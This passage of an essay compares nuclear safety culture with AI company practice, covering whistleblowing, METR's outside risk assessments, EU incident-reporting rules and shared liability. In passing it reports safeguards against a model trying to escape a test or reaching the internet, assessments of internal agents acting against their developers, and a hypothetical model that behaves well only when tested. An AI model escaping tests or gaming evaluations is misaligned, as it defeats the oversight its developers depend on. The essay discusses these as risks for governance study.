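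Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the safeguards the company then added. If a model aggressively tries to escape a test, or unexpectedly gets internet access, software now blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched transcripts from other recent tests and found more tests that people had set up wrongly, but none in which a model had broken into an outside system. In nuclear terms, the software adds a layer of defence in depth, which should work even when the people running the test are careless.

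### Raising concerns

American nuclear companies have a legal duty not to punish workers who report faults, whereas the European code treats this only as one of several signs of a healthy culture. The European indicator also concerns information for the authorities, so it is unclear how much it protects an employee who goes to a newspaper.

Protecting critics from punishment is not enough if nobody has to listen to them. Kroll and colleagues cite the engineers who repeatedly warned against launching Challenger in cold weather but had no power to stop it. They conclude that critics need protected channels, standing in the organization and the ability to affect decisions. Appointing an official critic is a poor substitute. In experiments, people whom researchers told to play devil's advocate had little effect on their groups, because the other members could tell that the objections were not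 sincere.

Rival companies want to hire AI researchers, which gives the researchers a source of power that few reactor mechanics have. Kroll and colleagues note that leading experts move when they think a firm is not serious about safety. A company that fears losing them has a reason to listen. But resignations also remove the people most likely to object. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team almost as soon as he and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, had left. Someone who leaves may also be unable to explain a danger publicly without revealing what the former employer considers a trade secret.

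### Outside assessors and peer review

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, access to their most capable internal models. The access included the raw text in which the models reason before they answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made further arrangements for outside evaluators, which they described in October and November 2026.

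METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. A nuclear assessor would ask whether staff are afraid to report a fault. Companies need to know both, because even a good monitoring system depends on someone reading the alert, taking it seriously and telling a manager who would rather not hear it.

Assessors could use much of the nuclear method for this unchanged. They could choose 30 researchers and engineers at random from the staff list and ask each about the last time somebody delayed a release because of a test result. They could then check the company's records for each delay and find out what happened to the person who asked for it. If nobody could name a case, the tests might never have found a serious problem, so the assessors would also have to read the test results. None of this requires an agreed definition of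 safety culture or a theory of how AI models work.

The assessors would also need a right of access. METR's pilot depended on companies agreeing to take part, while the NRC can carry out its own assessment at a poorly performing plant whether or not the owner agrees.

In 2025 Anthropic tested four models from its competitor OpenAI, and OpenAI tested Claude, in an exercise that resembled peer review. Each company relaxed some of its safety filters so they would not interfere with the other's tests. Both used the interfaces available to software developers, and Anthropic left out one of OpenAI's main reasoning models because it was incompatible with Anthropic's tools.

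OpenAI and Anthropic examined each other's products without visiting each other's operations. Such visits would be difficult because, unlike most of WANO's members, the two companies compete for the same customers, and a visiting engineer could learn a good deal about how a rival trains its models. Anthropic did publish its results, whereas WANO's reports stay confidential.

### A regulator with powers

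The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can ask for information, seek access to a model or have one recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Recalling a model is comparable to closing a reactor, and the authority to do so gives the Commission much more power than the IAEA has.

A nuclear company needs permission before it starts a reactor, but under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, an AI company only has to give the Commission's AI Office its safety report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 working days after release, when people are already using the model.

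The code's rules on incidents are closer to nuclear practice. A company must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten for a death. It must also look for the causes and report any patterns it has noticed, which can include data on near misses. A near miss can also require the company to update its safety report on the model. These rules call for the habits of learning from experience that INSAG wanted, and they set deadlines that an official can check.

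The Commission will probably struggle to act directly against a poor risk culture, since "comfortable" and "appropriately" are hard to enforce. The NRC had the same trouble and chose to record culture as a cause of faults it could prove. The Commission could similarly start from a late incident report.

### Whether AI companies are hostages of each other

Nuclear companies accepted peer review largely because an accident at one plant could close the others. American law also gave them a financial reason. The commentator Reddy explains that the Price-Anderson Act requires operators to buy as much private insurance as they can get. If a major accident costs more than that insurance covers, every licensed operator has to contribute, so each has a stake in how the others run their plants.

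A government could create the same interest among AI companies. If five companies had to share equally any damage beyond their insurance, an accident that left $10 billion unpaid would cost each of them $2 billion, whoever had caused it. All five would then want to know how the others tested their models. The law would need a way to decide whether a model had caused the damage, which is harder than deciding whether a reactor had. If somebody used a model to help plan a cyberattack, lawyers could argue for years about how much the model had contributed.

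Without such a law, the shared interest is weaker. Kroll and colleagues write that nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and finance changed when companies saw that their survival depended on safety, and that the technology industry has recognised this unevenly at best. A disaster at one AI company might bring strict rules for all of them, as Chernobyl led to nuclear plant closures in Italy, or it might just send that company's customers to its rivals. Executives who expect the second outcome have little reason to help a competitor avoid an accident.

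Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful about cooperation. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, where industry bodies helped improve safety, and make recommendations for two new groups, the Frontier Model Forum and a consortium around the US AI Safety Institute. They think such groups can use companies' expertise to reduce risks without overburdening the companies.

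This is plausible, but Simpson and colleagues chose two industries in which such bodies had worked, so the comparison cannot show how often such bodies fail. The nuclear bodies also did not work alone. The NRC regulated INPO's members, which must have made a colleague's advice easier to accept. Simpson and colleagues address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators, which suggests that they do not expect voluntary bodies to be enough.

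### Whether AI is too different

Reactor staff have limits for temperature, pressure and power, and can usually shut the reactor down when they are unsure, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the physics of reactors is well understood, while the inner workings of AI models remain a mystery even to their developers. Wasil and colleagues propose that regulators set a maximum probability for each kind of disaster, such as 1 in 100,000 for a major threat from AI-enabled biological weapons. American reactor designers have to keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. They can estimate that frequency from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable list of parts to start from.

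But the nuclear industry did not always know its safe limits either, as Chernobyl's lack of a rule on low-power operation showed. A questioning attitude matters most when knowledge is incomplete.

This reply is only partly convincing, because Soviet specialists did know about the fault in the control rods, and the designers failed to act. A good safety culture helps a warning reach the people who can use it, but it cannot supply a warning that nobody has. Culture can help with faults like the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests, which anyone who checked would have found. That check would fit on a checklist of the kind that Manheim thought unsuited to most AI risks. If a model had learned to behave well only when it was being tested, a conscientious team might follow every procedure and still miss the problem.

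A second objection is that nobody knows how to measure safety culture at an AI company. The nuclear industry had the same problem and went ahead with the concept anyway. Britain's nuclear regulator commissioned a model and a measure so that its industry could assess safety culture accurately and compare the results. *Development of a safety culture model and measure* (Shaw, 2023) reports that this work ended in July 2023, which was 32 years after INSAG-4. AI companies therefore need not wait for a good questionnaire before they protect people who report problems. But for much of those 32 years, regulators had no reliable way to tell whether an organization had a good safety culture or only appeared to.

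AI also changes faster than nuclear power. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) attributes the safe operation of existing reactors to decades of trial and error, shared information, and the training and accreditation of staff. The IAEA recommends a full assessment of a plant's culture every two or three years. Under the European code, companies should update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, because much can change in that time. A two-year-old culture survey might describe a company that was a third of its present size and worked on models it no longer sells. Some habits, such as stopping when a result looks wrong, should remain just as useful when the models change, but new employees have to learn them from colleagues who may have joined only months earlier.

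Competition may be the hardest difference to overcome. Nuclear managers also faced pressure to keep producing, but a power company that shut a reactor for a month lost a month's income, while an AI company that delays a model may fear losing its place in the market. Hendrycks and colleagues write that many employees of AI companies sincerely care about safety, but that their values "do not stand a chance" against the pressure to move faster. If they are right, a company that followed their advice to build a safety culture would fall behind those that ignored it, unless a regulator held all of them to the same standard, which Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend.
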